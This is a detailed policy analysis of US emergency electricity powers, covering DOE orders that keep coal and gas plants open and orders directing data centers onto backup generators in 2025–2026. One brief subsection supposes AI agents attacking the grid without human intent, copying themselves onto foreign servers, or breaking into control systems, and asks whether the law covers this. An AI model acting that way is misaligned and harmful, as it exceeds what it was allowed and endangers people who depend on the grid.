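The Secretary can give orders to NERC, its regional bodies, and any "owner, user, or operator" of the protected infrastructure. Congress did not define "user". In ordinary language, a data center that draws hundreds of megawatts directly from transmission lines is a user of those lines. The word must also cover someone who is neither an owner nor an operator, because it would otherwise be redundant.

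The provision on costs suggests a narrower meaning of "user". FERC can help owners, operators and users recover certain costs of compliance if they cannot do so through the price of the energy or services they sell. That makes sense for a company that uses the lines to trade electricity, but a typical data center only buys it. Congress also described the owners of designated defense facilities differently, as relying on the infrastructure that serves them. If buying electricity made somebody a user, an order could apply to a household.

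A data center that sells surplus power from its own plant to the grid would probably count. It is less clear whether one that only buys power over transmission lines would. The owner of one on local distribution lines would have a good argument that it does not count.

DOE could often avoid the question of whether a data center is a "user" by ordering the transmission owner to disconnect the site. The question matters more if DOE wants the data center itself to act, for example by starting its generators. Section 215A probably does not apply to a site with no grid connection, because the site uses no part of the bulk-power system.

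The Secretary could designate a data center doing important military work as a critical defense facility. DOE would then have a reason to protect the data center's power supply, and the owner would have to pay the full extra cost of any measures DOE imposed on the infrastructure serving it.

### Cyberattacks by AI agents

AI agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. If a person used them to attack the grid, the attack would clearly be a malicious act using electronic communication. The attacker does not have to be a foreign government, and officials do not have to know who the attacker is.

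It is less clear whether the law covers an attack on the grid by AI agents that no person intended, because Congress did not define "malicious". A company whose agents were responsible could argue that malice requires a human purpose and that the event was an accident, like a faulty software update. Congress listed one cause that involves no malice, the geomagnetic storm, which implies that other accidents do not count.

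The opposing argument is that people routinely call software malicious because of what it does, and that breaking into a control system is an attack whatever the motive. A president facing such a break-in would probably take that view, and a court might have little time to review the decision before a 15-day order expired.

The test for an effect on the grid is stricter. Agents that broke into a bank or copied themselves onto servers abroad would not create a grid security emergency. There might be one before any outage if agents got into a grid operator's control system, because imminent danger is enough.

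### The 2025 energy emergency and the three powers compared

President Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, but the declaration does not by itself activate any of these powers. He issued it under the National Emergencies Act, which grants no specific emergency powers (Kranz, 2026, *One year of Trump’s “Energy Emergency” in Context and in Court*). A declaration can unlock powers in other laws, but those laws often have their own conditions.

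Trump cited high energy prices caused by inadequate supply and infrastructure, and said hostile foreign actors had targeted domestic energy infrastructure. High prices are different from a severe gas shortage, and a general statement about past attacks does not identify a grid security emergency.

| | Gas supply emergency (1978) | Fuel Use Act, section 404 (1978) | Grid security emergency (2015) |
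|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Severe gas shortage that endangers high-priority uses | For a ban on gas or oil: a severe national energy shortage caused by an oil import interruption, sabotage or an act of God (1982 wording) | Cyberattack, electromagnetic pulse, geomagnetic storm or physical attack that harms grid reliability, or imminent danger of one |
| **Who decides** | President declares; Secretary of Energy issues orders | President only | President declares in writing; Secretary of Energy issues orders |
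| **Who can be ordered** | Gas suppliers and certain gas owners; large plants that can also burn oil | Large power plants and fuel-burning installations | NERC, its regional bodies, and owners, users and operators of protected infrastructure |
| **What can be ordered** | Sending gas to high-priority users; a ban or limit on burning gas | A ban on gas or oil as a primary fuel; allocation of coal | Measures necessary to protect or restore grid reliability |
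| **Time limit** | 120 days, renewable | 90 days; Congress reviews extensions | 15 days, renewable with a new presidential determination |
| **Known uses** | None | None | None |

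## Orders to keep retiring power plants running, from May 2025

In its orders to keep power plants open, DOE has cited Executive Order 14156, President Trump's January 2025 declaration of a national energy emergency. In it, Trump called the country's "insufficient energy production, transportation, refining, and generation" a threat to its economy, national security and foreign policy.

He gave DOE specific instructions in Executive Order 14262 on April 8, 2025. As the Congressional Research Service summarizes them, DOE had to:

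- issue emergency orders faster when a grid operator forecasts that it must interrupt supply to prevent a complete grid failure
- develop a uniform method for measuring the balance of supply and demand in each region
- write a protocol for identifying the plants that a region's reliability depends on and keeping them on the grid, using section 202(c) among other laws

The protocol also has to prevent some conversions, such as replacing a coal plant with a less dependable solar farm. Trump did not say how long DOE should keep a plant open, and the Congressional Research Service notes that officials could read his order as calling for action over several years or indefinitely. That reading is hard to reconcile with DOE's 1981 rules, which left long-term shortages to the utilities.

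### Seven plants in six states

DOE issued the first order on May 23, 2025, eight days before Consumers Energy planned to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan. The company had announced in 2021 that it would close Campbell 15 years early, and had bought a 1,200 MW gas plant elsewhere in the state. MISO approved the closure in March 2022 after finding no reliability problem, according to POWER (2026), a trade magazine that keeps a log of the orders. DOE relied on a newer assessment by NERC, which put MISO at "elevated risk" of running short of reserves when demand was high or plants produced little. DOE also cited Michigan's loss of about 2,700 MW of coal capacity since 2020.

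On May 30 DOE ordered two gas and oil units at Eddystone, near Philadelphia, to stay available. Constellation Energy had planned to shut them the next day and had put off maintenance. PJM had approved the closure but publicly supported DOE's order, citing its earlier warnings about plant retirements and growing demand. DOE has since renewed the order six times, most recently in *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical Generation Available in Mid-Atlantic* (2026).

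Four more coal plants received their first orders in the second half of December 2025. The seventh plant was Stanton, in Orlando, Florida. It is owned by the city's Orlando Utilities Commission (OUC), whose board voted in 2021 to retire Unit 1. WUSF's *Health experts say keeping an Orlando coal plant open is driving up* (2026) explains that the retirement had to begin with an "extended cold shutdown", which OUC planned to start by the end of May 2026. DOE issued its first order for the plant on June 4 and renewed it for a second time on November 30, as it announced in *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026).

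No grid operator appears to have requested any of these orders, according to the Congressional Research Service. The table shows their status on December 1, 2026. Most of the dates come from the Department of Energy's running list, *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026), and most of the capacities come from POWER.

| Plant | State | Fuel | Capacity (MW) | First order | Renewals | Current order ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
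| J.H. Campbell | Michigan | Coal | 1,420 | May 23, 2025 | 6 | February 12, 2027 |
| Eddystone, Units 3 and 4 | Pennsylvania | Gas and oil | 760 | May 30, 2025 | 6 | February 18, 2027 |
| Centralia, Unit 2 | Washington | Coal | 730 | December 16, 2025 | 3 | December 11, 2026 |
| Schahfer, Units 17 and 18 | Indiana | Coal | 847 | December 23, 2025 | 3 | December 18, 2026 |
| F.B. Culley, Unit 2 | Indiana | Coal | 103 | December 23, 2025 | 3 | December 18, 2026 |
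| Craig, Unit 1 | Colorado | Coal | 446 | December 30, 2025 | 3 | December 25, 2026 |
| Stanton, Unit 1 | Florida | Coal | 465 | June 4, 2026 | 2 | February 28, 2027 |

The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39* (2026), the August 2026 renewal, lists Campbell's capacity as 1,420 MW, while POWER gives 1,560 MW and Energy Central, an industry website, gives 1,332 MW. The highest figure is probably the generators' rated maximum. The lower two may be what the plant can deliver after powering its own equipment, or may count only Consumers' share, since other companies own part of the plant.

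Together the seven plants can produce about 4.8 gigawatts (GW; one gigawatt is 1,000 MW). DOE says more than 17 GW of coal capacity avoided closing in 2025. The five coal plants that received orders that year account for about a fifth of this, so most of it stayed open without an order.

The seven Campbell orders will cover about 630 days by February 2027. That would match the 2017 to 2019 case in Virginia, but there is no transmission line or similar project whose completion would end the Campbell orders. DOE issued the seventh order two months after the D.C. Circuit threw out the first.

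### What an order requires

Under the August 2026 order, MISO and Consumers had to take all measures necessary to keep Campbell available. MISO decided when the plant ran and how much it produced using economic dispatch, which runs the cheapest available plants first. MISO also had to report to DOE every day on whether the plant had complied. The federal environmental agency DOE consulted proposed no extra conditions.

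DOE also specified that Campbell would not count as a capacity resource, so utilities cannot use it to show they have enough supply for the coming year. This should keep the orders from pushing other suppliers out of MISO's capacity auction, but it also means customers pay for Campbell on top of the capacity their utilities have to secure.

Economic dispatch can conflict with the 2015 amendment's limit to necessary hours, because a coal plant can be the cheapest option on a mild day when power is plentiful. DOE's list describes the Craig order of September 25 and the Campbell order of November 13 as allowing economic dispatch "only during" the necessary hours. Its descriptions of earlier orders for both plants mention only keeping costs down. The new wording appeared after the September court ruling.

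DOE argues for keeping plants in continuous service because a closed coal plant is hard to bring back. Workers leave, contracts and permits lapse, and the owner may start taking equipment apart. DOE concluded that Campbell must keep operating for as long as a shortage exists and is likely to persist, which could be years in MISO. MISO has a fast track for connecting new plants, but DOE expects those plants to be at least three years away, and buyers of large gas turbines were waiting one to seven years for delivery.

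It makes sense not to dismantle a plant that the region may need next winter, but the same argument would apply to almost any old plant in a region with growing demand, and it includes no point at which the owner could close the plant.

### DOE's forecast for 2030

DOE's *Resource Adequacy Report*, published on July 7, 2025, set out the uniform method that Trump had asked for. It adapted a model that NERC had used to study how much power regions can send each other. For each hour of the year, the model compares demand with what power plants could produce, based on past weather and equipment failures. Regions with spare power send it to regions that are short, within the limits of the lines between them. An hour in which supply still falls short is a loss-of-load hour.

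DOE's standard allows at most 2.4 of these hours a year. The electricity that customers need but don't get must also stay below 0.002 percent of the year's total demand.

DOE assumed that demand would grow by 101 GW by 2030, including 50 GW from data centers. Other organizations' forecasts for data centers ranged from 35 to 108 GW. DOE called 50 GW a "midpoint", though it is much closer to the bottom of that range, but it is in line with central estimates from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

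DOE expected companies to add 209 GW of new generation by 2030, of which only 22 GW would be "firm", meaning able to run whatever the weather. DOE then compared a future in which 104 GW of existing firm plants close with one in which none do. The Congressional Research Service reports the results.

| Case | Loss-of-load hours a year |
|---|---|
| Current system | 8.1 |
| 2030, with 104 GW of closures | 817 |
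| 2030, with no closures | 269.9 |

The Department of Energy (2025) announced these results with a warning that blackouts could increase by 100 times. The figure of 817 hours measures how far the assumed demand exceeds the assumed supply, and is not a prediction of how long people will be without power. In the study itself, DOE explains that grid operators would not let demand grow until it endangered the system, and describes the missing electricity as "unrealizable AI and data center load growth". If the power isn't there, utilities can delay connecting new data centers, or developers can build their own plants.

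In *Resource adequacy*, a Niskanen Center commentary, Sercy and Levine (2025) note that other analysts questioned the near-term blackout projections. They still thought DOE was right to draw attention to the subject. DOE acknowledged that regional grid operators' and utilities' data and engineering studies could have improved its work.

In a filing against one of the Eddystone renewals, the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council and its allies objected to the use of such forecasts in emergency orders. They argued that possible growth over the next five years is not a near-term emergency, and that DOE had ignored recent developments that reduce the long-term risk.

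Even if the forecast is right, it only modestly supports the orders. With no closures, the model still produces more than 100 times as many shortage hours as DOE's standard allows. The seven plants amount to less than 5 percent of the 104 GW in the closure case. New power plants and lines, or slower growth in demand, would have to fill most of the gap.

DOE's evidence for MISO was more immediate but mixed. In the August 2026 order, DOE cited a NERC finding that the region was at high risk of shortfalls over the next five years, and a 2.5 GW rise in the region's expected summer peak. The order also includes NERC's view, from its latest winter assessment, that MISO was at normal risk in 2026 and elevated risk in 2027. MISO had reported that the capacity offered in its spring 2026 auction grew faster than demand, but warned that it needed new plants sooner to serve large loads.

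### AI demand as a reason for the orders

In his April 2025 order, Trump had already attributed part of an "unprecedented surge in electricity demand" to AI data centers. In its July study, DOE described the power supply as necessary to "win the AI arms race". A year later, AI was one of the stated reasons for keeping Campbell open.

The August 2026 order quotes an April 2026 memorandum in which Trump made a finding under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents support industries needed for national defense. He wrote that without enough coal power the country would lack stable electricity for military sites, industry and AI. DOE then called data center growth "a new and unexpected source of load growth". The word "unexpected" helps DOE because it echoes the definition of an emergency in the 1981 rules.

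Some of the evidence that followed was weak. DOE cited an online list to show that more than 20 AI companies operate in Michigan. But an AI company with an office in Detroit may rent its computing power from a data center in another state, so the number of companies is a poor measure of demand on Michigan's grid. Consumers' plan to supply 1 GW to a single new data center, out of 9 GW of possible projects, was a better example. However, Consumers had announced these projects to investors, so they were hardly unexpected.

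*DOE orders OUC’s 465-MW coal unit in Florida to continue running* (Howland, 2026) reports that DOE wanted the Stanton unit partly to help serve potential data centers, although the state was at "normal risk" for long-term energy adequacy. According to the order, as quoted by WUSF, Florida's long-term projections "lag behind what is needed to support new data centers and other large loads".

DOE's defenders could answer that developers can build a data center faster than a utility can build a power plant, so waiting for an actual shortage would mean acting too late. That is a reasonable argument for planning ahead, but a less convincing one for an emergency order, because a utility short of power can make a new data center wait. In all these orders, DOE used its emergency power to increase the supply available to AI and treated AI's demand as something the grid had to meet.

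### What the orders cost and who pays

Consumers Energy has published the most detailed cost figures. Its first claim, *Cost Recovery Filing Pursuant to Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act* (2026), covers the May 2025 order. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported a net cost of $42 million for that period, after subtracting $78 million in revenue from MISO's market. The net cost from the second order through March 2026 was another $138 million.

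By June 30, 2026, the net cost of keeping Campbell open had reached $259 million, after subtracting $239 million in market revenue, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026), which relays Utility Dive's reporting. Electricity sales therefore covered slightly less than half of the plant's costs, and the loss averaged about $640,000 a day.

The cost of keeping the plant open kept rising over the summer. Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*, put Consumers' spending at more than $300 million. UA.News (2026), citing the news site Electrek, reports in *US Department of Energy issues seventh order preventing Michigan coal plant closure* that the company expects to claim $303 million through September 30.

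Figures for the other plants come mostly from opponents of the orders. The Sierra Club, an environmental group fighting the orders in court, estimated early on that six plants had cost customers more than $230 million, Utility Dive reported. By June 2026 its estimate was about $550 million a year, or $1.5 million a day, according to *DOE emergency orders are incurring additional costs. What are the benefits?* (Howland, 2026). This estimate probably leaves out Stanton, because the plant-by-plant method that the Sierra Club (2026) updated in May covers six plants. *Trump Orders to Keep Florida Coal Plant Running Cost Ratepayers Millions* (Green, 2026) reports an Environmental Defense Fund estimate for Stanton of $25.6 million by mid-November.

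If DOE stopped more plants from closing, costs could rise to between $3 billion and nearly $6 billion a year by the end of Trump's term, the consultancy Grid Strategies estimated in a study reported in Canary Media's *Forcing dirty power plants to stay open would cost Americans billions*. Four environmental groups that oppose the orders paid for the study, but its estimate for Campbell was too low. The study put the plant's cost at about $139 million a year, according to Earthjustice, one of the four groups, while the actual cost through June 2026 ran at about $234 million a year.

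In August 2025 FERC approved cost-sharing rules for the Campbell and Eddystone plants. Campbell's net costs go to utilities across MISO's northern and central zones, because DOE ordered the plant to run for the benefit of the region. Those utilities can pass the costs on to their customers, which shifts part of the cost to people in states that had no say in the plant's future. A Consumers executive told investors that the company was trying to make sure Michigan customers were "held harmless", Utility Dive reported. In December 2025 FERC approved a standing rule for PJM that spreads the cost of such orders across its region.

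Consumers Energy has to pay first and claim the money back afterwards. FERC had still not approved its request for the first $42 million months after the company filed it. OUC does not belong to a regional market like MISO or PJM, so its own customers in Orlando will probably pay for Stanton.

None of these figures includes the health effects of burning coal. WUSF describes a 2023 study that linked fine particles from coal plants to 460,000 deaths over more than two decades, and to more than twice the mortality risk of fine particles from other sources. Some of the harm from keeping these plants open would have occurred anyway if the replacement power also came from coal, but Consumers had bought a gas plant and OUC planned to move away from coal.

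### Whether the orders prevented blackouts

In November 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that keeping coal plants such as Campbell available "has prevented blackouts and likely saved lives". FOX 17's *Energy Department orders Michigan coal plant to remain available* (2026) reports that DOE cited a study by FERC, NERC and NERC's regional bodies of the previous winter's extreme cold. DOE argued that the cold had shown the need for plants that can run on demand.

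MISO's grid came under strain during the orders. POWER counts alerts on at least 40 of the 69 days from June 11 to August 18, 2025, including an Energy Emergency Alert on June 23. On January 24, 2026, during Winter Storm Fern, MISO declared a level 2 alert in its northern and central regions because of plant outages, high demand and limits on moving power. Howland found that some of the plants under orders ran when supply was tight and may have helped.

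But many alerts are precautions against hot or severe weather, and at level 2 an operator has not yet begun cutting off firm customers. To show that Campbell prevented a blackout, DOE would have to identify an hour when MISO would have run out of power without the plant, even after using its other emergency measures. The August 2026 order does not identify such an hour and relies on the alerts and on Campbell's total output of 1,431,336 megawatt-hours from January to May 2026.

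That output averages about 395 MW, or 28 percent of the capacity DOE gives for the plant. DOE called it evidence of "vital generation capacity". But a monthly total doesn't show whether Campbell was running in the hours when supply was tight. Under economic dispatch, much of its electricity may have replaced slightly more expensive electricity from another available plant.

The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a research group, found that many of the units had generated power "only rarely" while their costs continued, Energy Central reports. Critics are wrong to treat low output as proof that a plant is useless, because a backup plant is supposed to run rarely, and a few hours during a winter storm could justify a year of expense. Judging whether they did requires hourly records of each plant's output and the region's remaining reserves.

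Keeping an old plant running can also delay a new one. The Natural Resources Defense Council and its allies argued that the Eddystone units take up room on the transmission system that new generators could use. Constellation had already transferred the rights to send power into the grid there. If the objection is correct, the orders make the region somewhat safer this winter but slow the new supply it needs later.

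DOE's most specific claim is that Stanton Unit 1 kept people safe by generating 66,230 megawatt-hours between January 31 and February 6, 2026, when cold weather reached Florida. That is roughly 85 percent of the unit's capacity for the week, which is good evidence that Orlando used it heavily. But the order that delayed the unit's shutdown came four months later, so it would have been available that week anyway. The emergency orders that OUC had requested for the storm let its power plants and certain backup generators exceed their pollution limits.

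## Orders to run data centers on their own generators, from January 2026

The orders for Campbell and the other old plants added to the grid's supply. In January 2026 DOE began applying section 202(c) to generators owned by the grid's customers. When a data center runs on its own generators during a shortage, its computers keep working and the utility can send the power the data center would have used to other customers. DOE is not known to have required customers to supply their own power before.

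Energy Secretary Chris Wright raised the idea publicly in December 2025. "We have 35 gigawatts of backup generators that are just sitting there today," he said (Wittenberg 2026, *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*). That is about seven times the combined capacity of the seven plants DOE has kept open.

On January 22, 2026, with a winter storm approaching, Wright wrote to the country's Reliability Coordinators and Balancing Authorities. In the letter (Department of Energy, *Leveraging Backup Generation Facilities During Energy Emergencies*, 2026), he put the idle backup capacity at "tens of gigawatts". He offered to authorize grid operators to direct backup generators to run as a last resort before EEA 3, when utilities cut off firm customers. An operator could start the process "even merely by phone call", although the department's 1981 rules ask applicants for 30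 days of data.

DOE did not explain in the letter how it had counted the generators, and grid operators did not have a ready list of them. In January, both ERCOT and PJM expected DOE to tell them which customers had backup generation. In April, PJM used its *Manual 13 Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure Summer Prep* (2026) to ask utilities how many megawatts their large customers could switch to backup generation, and how quickly. The national total is therefore a poor estimate of how much backup generation an operator could use in a particular hour.

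### Winter Storm Fern

ERCOT applied first, on January 24. It expected demand of about 84,000 MW on Monday morning, above its winter record of 80,560 MW. ERCOT's *Request for Emergency Order Under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act* (2026) sought authority over "certain customers" that the Department of Energy (DOE) would identify. DOE granted the request at 7:34 the same evening, but its *Order No. 202-26-01* covered backup generation at data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites in general, with some exemptions.

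PJM followed on January 26 with *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)*, in which Bryson (2026), its senior vice president for operations, also asked for authority over data centers that DOE had specifically identified. PJM said at the time that it was working with DOE to find customers who had volunteered, according to PA Environment Daily (2026). But DOE's *Order No. 202-26-06*, issued the same evening, did not depend on volunteers. Three days later, PJM told data center owners in its *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026) that the order was "a requirement".

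Duke Energy, which balances its own grid in the Carolinas, had asked for permission to run certain backup units at full output despite their pollution limits. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-07* instead authorized Duke to direct backup generation at data centers and other large sites. All three applicants thus received broader authority than they requested.

On January 31, as the cold reached Florida, DOE issued three more orders, to the Florida Municipal Power Agency, the city of Lakeland and the Orlando Utilities Commission. DOE describes the Lakeland order as letting the city run specified units when it needed them, and the other two as letting certain backup units exceed their pollution limits. DOE does not mention directing data centers in any of these descriptions, so the orders look more like the older permissions for power plants.

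### The orders through October 2026

Apart from the Florida orders, DOE issued 13 orders on backup generation between January 24 and October 12, 2026, and extended four of them. Its list of orders includes no others through November 13. The dates in the table include extensions.

| Recipient | Order number | Issued | In force through | Also covers power plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 202-26-01 | January 24 | January 27 | No |
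| PJM | 202-26-06 | January 26 | February 2 | No |
| Duke Energy (Carolinas and Progress) | 202-26-07 | January 26 | February 3 | No |
| PJM | 202-26-23 | May 18 | May 20 | No |
| PJM | 202-26-33 | June 30 | July 7 | No |
| PJM | 202-26-35 | July 14 | July 21 | Yes |
| SPP | 202-26-36 | July 20 | July 21 | Yes |
| SPP | 202-26-37 | July 26 | August 10 | Yes |
| PJM | 202-26-41 | September 1 | September 8 | Yes |
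| Duke Energy Carolinas | 202-26-43 | September 3 | September 8 | Yes |
| PJM | 202-26-45 | September 17 | September 18 | Yes |
| Duke Energy Carolinas | 202-26-48 | September 18 | September 21 | Yes |
| PJM | 202-26-50 | October 12 | October 16 | Yes |

At first, grid operators that wanted help with both power plants and backup generators applied for two separate orders. On July 13, PJM's chief operating officer combined the two in *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (Bresler, 2026), and Bryson's request of September 1 did the same. Every later order in the table covers both. By then, PJM's requests routinely included backup generators, a measure that had been new in January.

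The October order came when demand was fairly low. *Energy Department Orders PJM To Dispatch Units, Backup Power Through Mid-October* (Hayek, 2026) reports that PJM forecast demand of about 111,500 MW for October 13. That was roughly 50,000 MW below the peak PJM had forecast for early July, but it expected 61,591 MW of generation to be out of service. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* attributes the shortage to unusually warm weather during planned maintenance.

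PJM had anticipated this problem in June, when its dispatch manager, Dajewski (2026), told members in *Manual 13, Emergency Operations* that supply was running short on days that were neither hot nor cold enough to trigger PJM's weather alerts. PJM expected more such days as demand grew faster than new generation. If that forecast is right, requests for these orders will also come outside heat waves and winter storms.

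### The May 2026 order, clause by clause

The orders follow a common template. Order No. 202-26-23, which DOE issued to PJM on May 18, is a good example because it has no provisions for power plants.

Wright based the May emergency on "an abrupt, unexpected increase in demand" relative to earlier forecasts, shortages of electricity and generating facilities, and "other causes". He limited it to PJM's region and to May 18 through May 20. In January he had declared an emergency "this winter across the continental United States", which is much harder to tie to one storm.

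In the May 17 application, Bryson wrote that PJM forecast peaks of about 135,000 MW and reserves of less than 5,800 MW. PJM also expected 40,400 MW of generation to be out of service, much of it for maintenance before the summer. Its peak in the summer of 2025 had been more than 160,000 MW, so the outages probably did more than the heat to reduce reserves. PJM was especially worried about Maryland, Virginia and Washington, where transmission limits could block power from elsewhere.

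**Who must comply (clauses A and B).** DOE directed both PJM and "backup generation resources" to comply, without naming any company or site. PJM may direct these resources at data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites. They include generators and batteries, whether or not the equipment can run in step with the grid. DOE set no minimum size for a large site. When Bryson applied for the next order in June, he proposed a threshold of 50 MW at each connection point.

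PJM can use this authority only just before or during EEA 3. Clause B then "requires the operation" of the equipment and allows time for an orderly shutdown afterwards. None of the clauses sets a penalty for an owner who refuses, although the Federal Power Act has general penalties for violating orders issued under it.

PJM had also asked for authority to use the generators when flows on the transmission system approached a critical limit, but the order mentions only EEA 3. In June, PJM revised its emergency manual and stopped linking transmission emergencies to energy emergency alerts. It is therefore unclear whether an order with this wording would cover a local power line problem when the region as a whole had enough generation.

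Clause C of the order exempts backup generation that serves "a critical reliability or backup need". DOE's examples are defense and homeland security sites, first responders, air traffic control, hospitals, 911 call centers, water and wastewater plants, and natural gas pipelines and gathering facilities. In his January letter, Wright had said only that sites such as hospitals and military bases should not have to run their generators early in an emergency.

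The clause ends with "other similar facilities", so its scope is open to dispute. A data center that runs software for 911 centers could reasonably claim the exemption, but one that trains AI models for commercial use would have a weaker claim unless it also served a military or comparable customer.

**Pollution (clauses D, E and H).** The generators may run only at the times and within the limits that PJM sets. Owners must still monitor emissions, report them and keep records as far as the emergency allows, and ordinary environmental law applies again when the order expires. In January, DOE also said that owners must still pay emission fees and buy any required offsets or allowances, but the May order omits that sentence.

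Under clause F, if PJM directs any generators to run, it has to send DOE a list of them within one day. DOE can also ask for information about environmental effects.

Under clauses G and I, affected parties must file with FERC any rate changes the order makes necessary, they can recover costs under section 202(c), and the generators do not count as capacity resources. DOE applied the same capacity rule to Campbell.

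**Expiry (clause J).** The order ended at 11:59 p.m. on May 20. PJM had to ask for any renewal before then.

### From PJM's request to the switch

PJM wrote its first procedure for moving data centers onto backup power during Winter Storm Fern. After months of discussion with utilities, its members approved a permanent version on June 24, which took effect immediately. Dajewski's presentation and the manual text from PJM (2026) describe the sequence:

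1. PJM notifies DOE when it issues or expects an EEA 1 and believes the shortage could reach EEA 3. It then applies for an order. Without one, the rest of the backup procedure does not apply.
2. PJM uses its ordinary emergency measures, up to deploying all available generation.
3. PJM issues an "Emergency Use of Backup Generators Warning". Utilities and PJM work out how much demand backup generation could serve in each zone, as the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, explains.
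4. PJM issues an "Emergency Use of Backup Generators Action" and gives each transmission owner an amount in megawatts. The affected sites have to be running on backup power within 15 minutes.
5. If supply is still short, PJM lowers the voltage slightly to reduce demand, and then orders utilities to cut off firm customers.

PJM waits to reduce voltage until the data centers have switched to backup generation, because it counts the relief from a voltage reduction as part of its reserves. It calls on backup generation first in zones that are short of power, but intends to use it everywhere, as far as practicable, before moving to the next step.

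PJM contacts the transmission owner rather than the data center. The transmission owner works with the local distribution company or retail supplier, which usually reaches the data center through its account representative. The data center then starts its generators and moves its equipment onto them. To return to grid power, it has to coordinate with the transmission owner.

Fifteen minutes is not long for a chain of three or four organizations to act. In the January version of the procedure, PJM would declare EEA 3 once transmission owners reported trying to reach the data centers, whether or not any had switched to their generators. In its April survey, PJM asked utilities whether a site could switch immediately, within 30 minutes, within an hour, or more slowly. Sites that need 30 minutes would be too slow for the June procedure.

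PJM scheduled a drill for May 19 to simulate the new step. That date turned out to be the second day of the May emergency order.

### An order to generate, not to disconnect

DOE based these orders on the word "generation" in section 202(c). It described them as a new tool beyond the voluntary reductions grid operators could already request.

The order does not require a data center to stop computing, reduce its workload or switch off chips. If its generators can power the whole site, it can comply without interrupting its work. A data center with no backup generation has nothing to run under the order. If the generators can power only part of the site, the order does not specify what should happen to the rest.

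News reports often described the orders differently. *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* (Zhang, 2026) and *PJM gets emergency approval to curtail data centers, large loads* (Utility Dive, 2026) both used "curtail" for the May order. These headlines mislead general readers, who would probably conclude that DOE had let PJM shut data centers down, although an engineer could defend the word because the site's draw from the grid does fall.

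PJM's applications also discussed disconnecting data centers. Many backup systems start automatically when they detect a loss of utility power, so a utility can move a site onto its generators simply by disconnecting it. In May Bryson asked DOE to "expressly allow" utilities to disconnect data centers for this purpose. DOE authorized PJM only to "call upon" utilities "to implement this order as needed".

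Bryson asked DOE again in June, this time to make clear that utilities could take "lawful actions" to bring the generators online, including disconnecting large customers. The July 3 extension, the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), again does not expressly permit utilities to disconnect anyone.

PJM could argue that implementing an order "as needed" includes opening a switch when a customer won't start its generators. A data center owner could answer that DOE was asked for that authority twice and did not clearly grant it. The owner's reading seems somewhat stronger, at least for a site that would lose all power because its generators failed or were too small. Even on PJM's reading, the purpose of disconnecting the site would be to get its generators running, and leaving it without any power would not achieve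 that.

The dispute may matter little in a severe shortage, because once PJM reaches EEA 3, it can order utilities to shed firm load under its existing procedures. A data center that refused to switch to its own generators could then lose grid supply along with other customers.

### Whether anyone has used the authority

PJM did not need the order during Winter Storm Fern, according to Dajewski. It is known to have come closest to needing it on the evening of July 2, when conditions "nearly compelled" it to direct backup generation, as DOE wrote when it extended the order the next day. PJM had forecast peaks of 159,563 MW for July 1 and about 162,860 MW for July 2, which could have set a record.

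*Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* reports that during that record demand, PJM warned data centers and other large users to be ready to switch to backup power within 15 minutes. PJM told Hoplamazian, the article's author, later in July that it had never used the authority and had not required any large customer to switch. SPP also said it had not used its authority.

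No grid operator is known to have used the orders that followed, or the orders to ERCOT and Duke, but the public record would not necessarily show it if one had. The Department of Energy's web page for the June and July orders to PJM, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), lists only the applications and the orders. Grid operators email their reports of any use to DOE, and the orders don't require DOE to publish them.

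One apparent exception is the American Public Power Association's (2026) statement that backup generation "was used in February" under three emergency orders in Florida, presumably those of January 31, which remained in force into February. The association does not say whose generators ran, and the orders gave utilities relief for units in their service areas, so the statement is not good evidence that any data center switched to its own generators.

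An order could help even if it is never used. A data center that receives a warning may check its fuel, call in staff or test its generators, and PJM can plan on some relief before it cuts off households. But nobody has yet shown how many megawatts of demand would leave the grid within 15 minutes.

### Pollution, authority and cost

Most of the criticism concerns air pollution. Many backup generators burn diesel, and regulators normally limit how many hours they can run each year. Hours run under these orders do not count toward that limit. Wittenberg reports that the orders could expose nearby communities to dangerous emissions. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, warns that states in PJM's region could end up with huge data centers without reliable power, and with emergency orders to run "extremely polluting" generators.

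Wright dismissed this concern in December: "Emissions rules or whatever … people, come on." DOE made a better case in its letter and orders, citing the more than 200 deaths during Winter Storm Uri in 2021. A few hours of diesel exhaust would usually do less harm than a long blackout in freezing weather. The limits on when generators can run also support DOE's position. The critics' argument would become much stronger if grid operators began to rely on the generators many days a year, especially in northern Virginia, where many data centers are close together and near homes.

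DOE's authority over a customer's equipment is less certain. DOE relies on the statute's reference to "generation", which is not expressly limited to generation by utilities. The 1941 order to Carolina Aluminum, a manufacturer with its own dams, gives this reading some historical support. However, DOE exempted hospitals and industrial cogenerators from its 1981 rules. A backup generator that cannot feed the grid also has a weaker connection to the interstate power system than a dam that delivers electricity to other users.

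States have an interest too, because they regulate the retail service that most data centers buy. PJM acknowledged this in its January notice and called for more coordination with states whose rules govern a utility's emergency procedures. In October FERC rejected part of PJM's separate proposal for standing rules on cutting power to large customers, partly because it would intrude on state authority. The decision suggests that PJM would have a weaker legal case without an emergency order, although it did not concern section 202(c). Until an operator directs a data center to switch to its own generators, the owner has little reason to take the question to court.

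Switching to generators could be expensive for a large site. Diesel generators use roughly 70 gallons of fuel per megawatt-hour, so a 100 MW data center would burn about 7,000 gallons an hour. DOE says the costs are recoverable. But data centers buy electricity and have no customers to bill for it, and DOE has not explained how they would claim the costs or who would pay.

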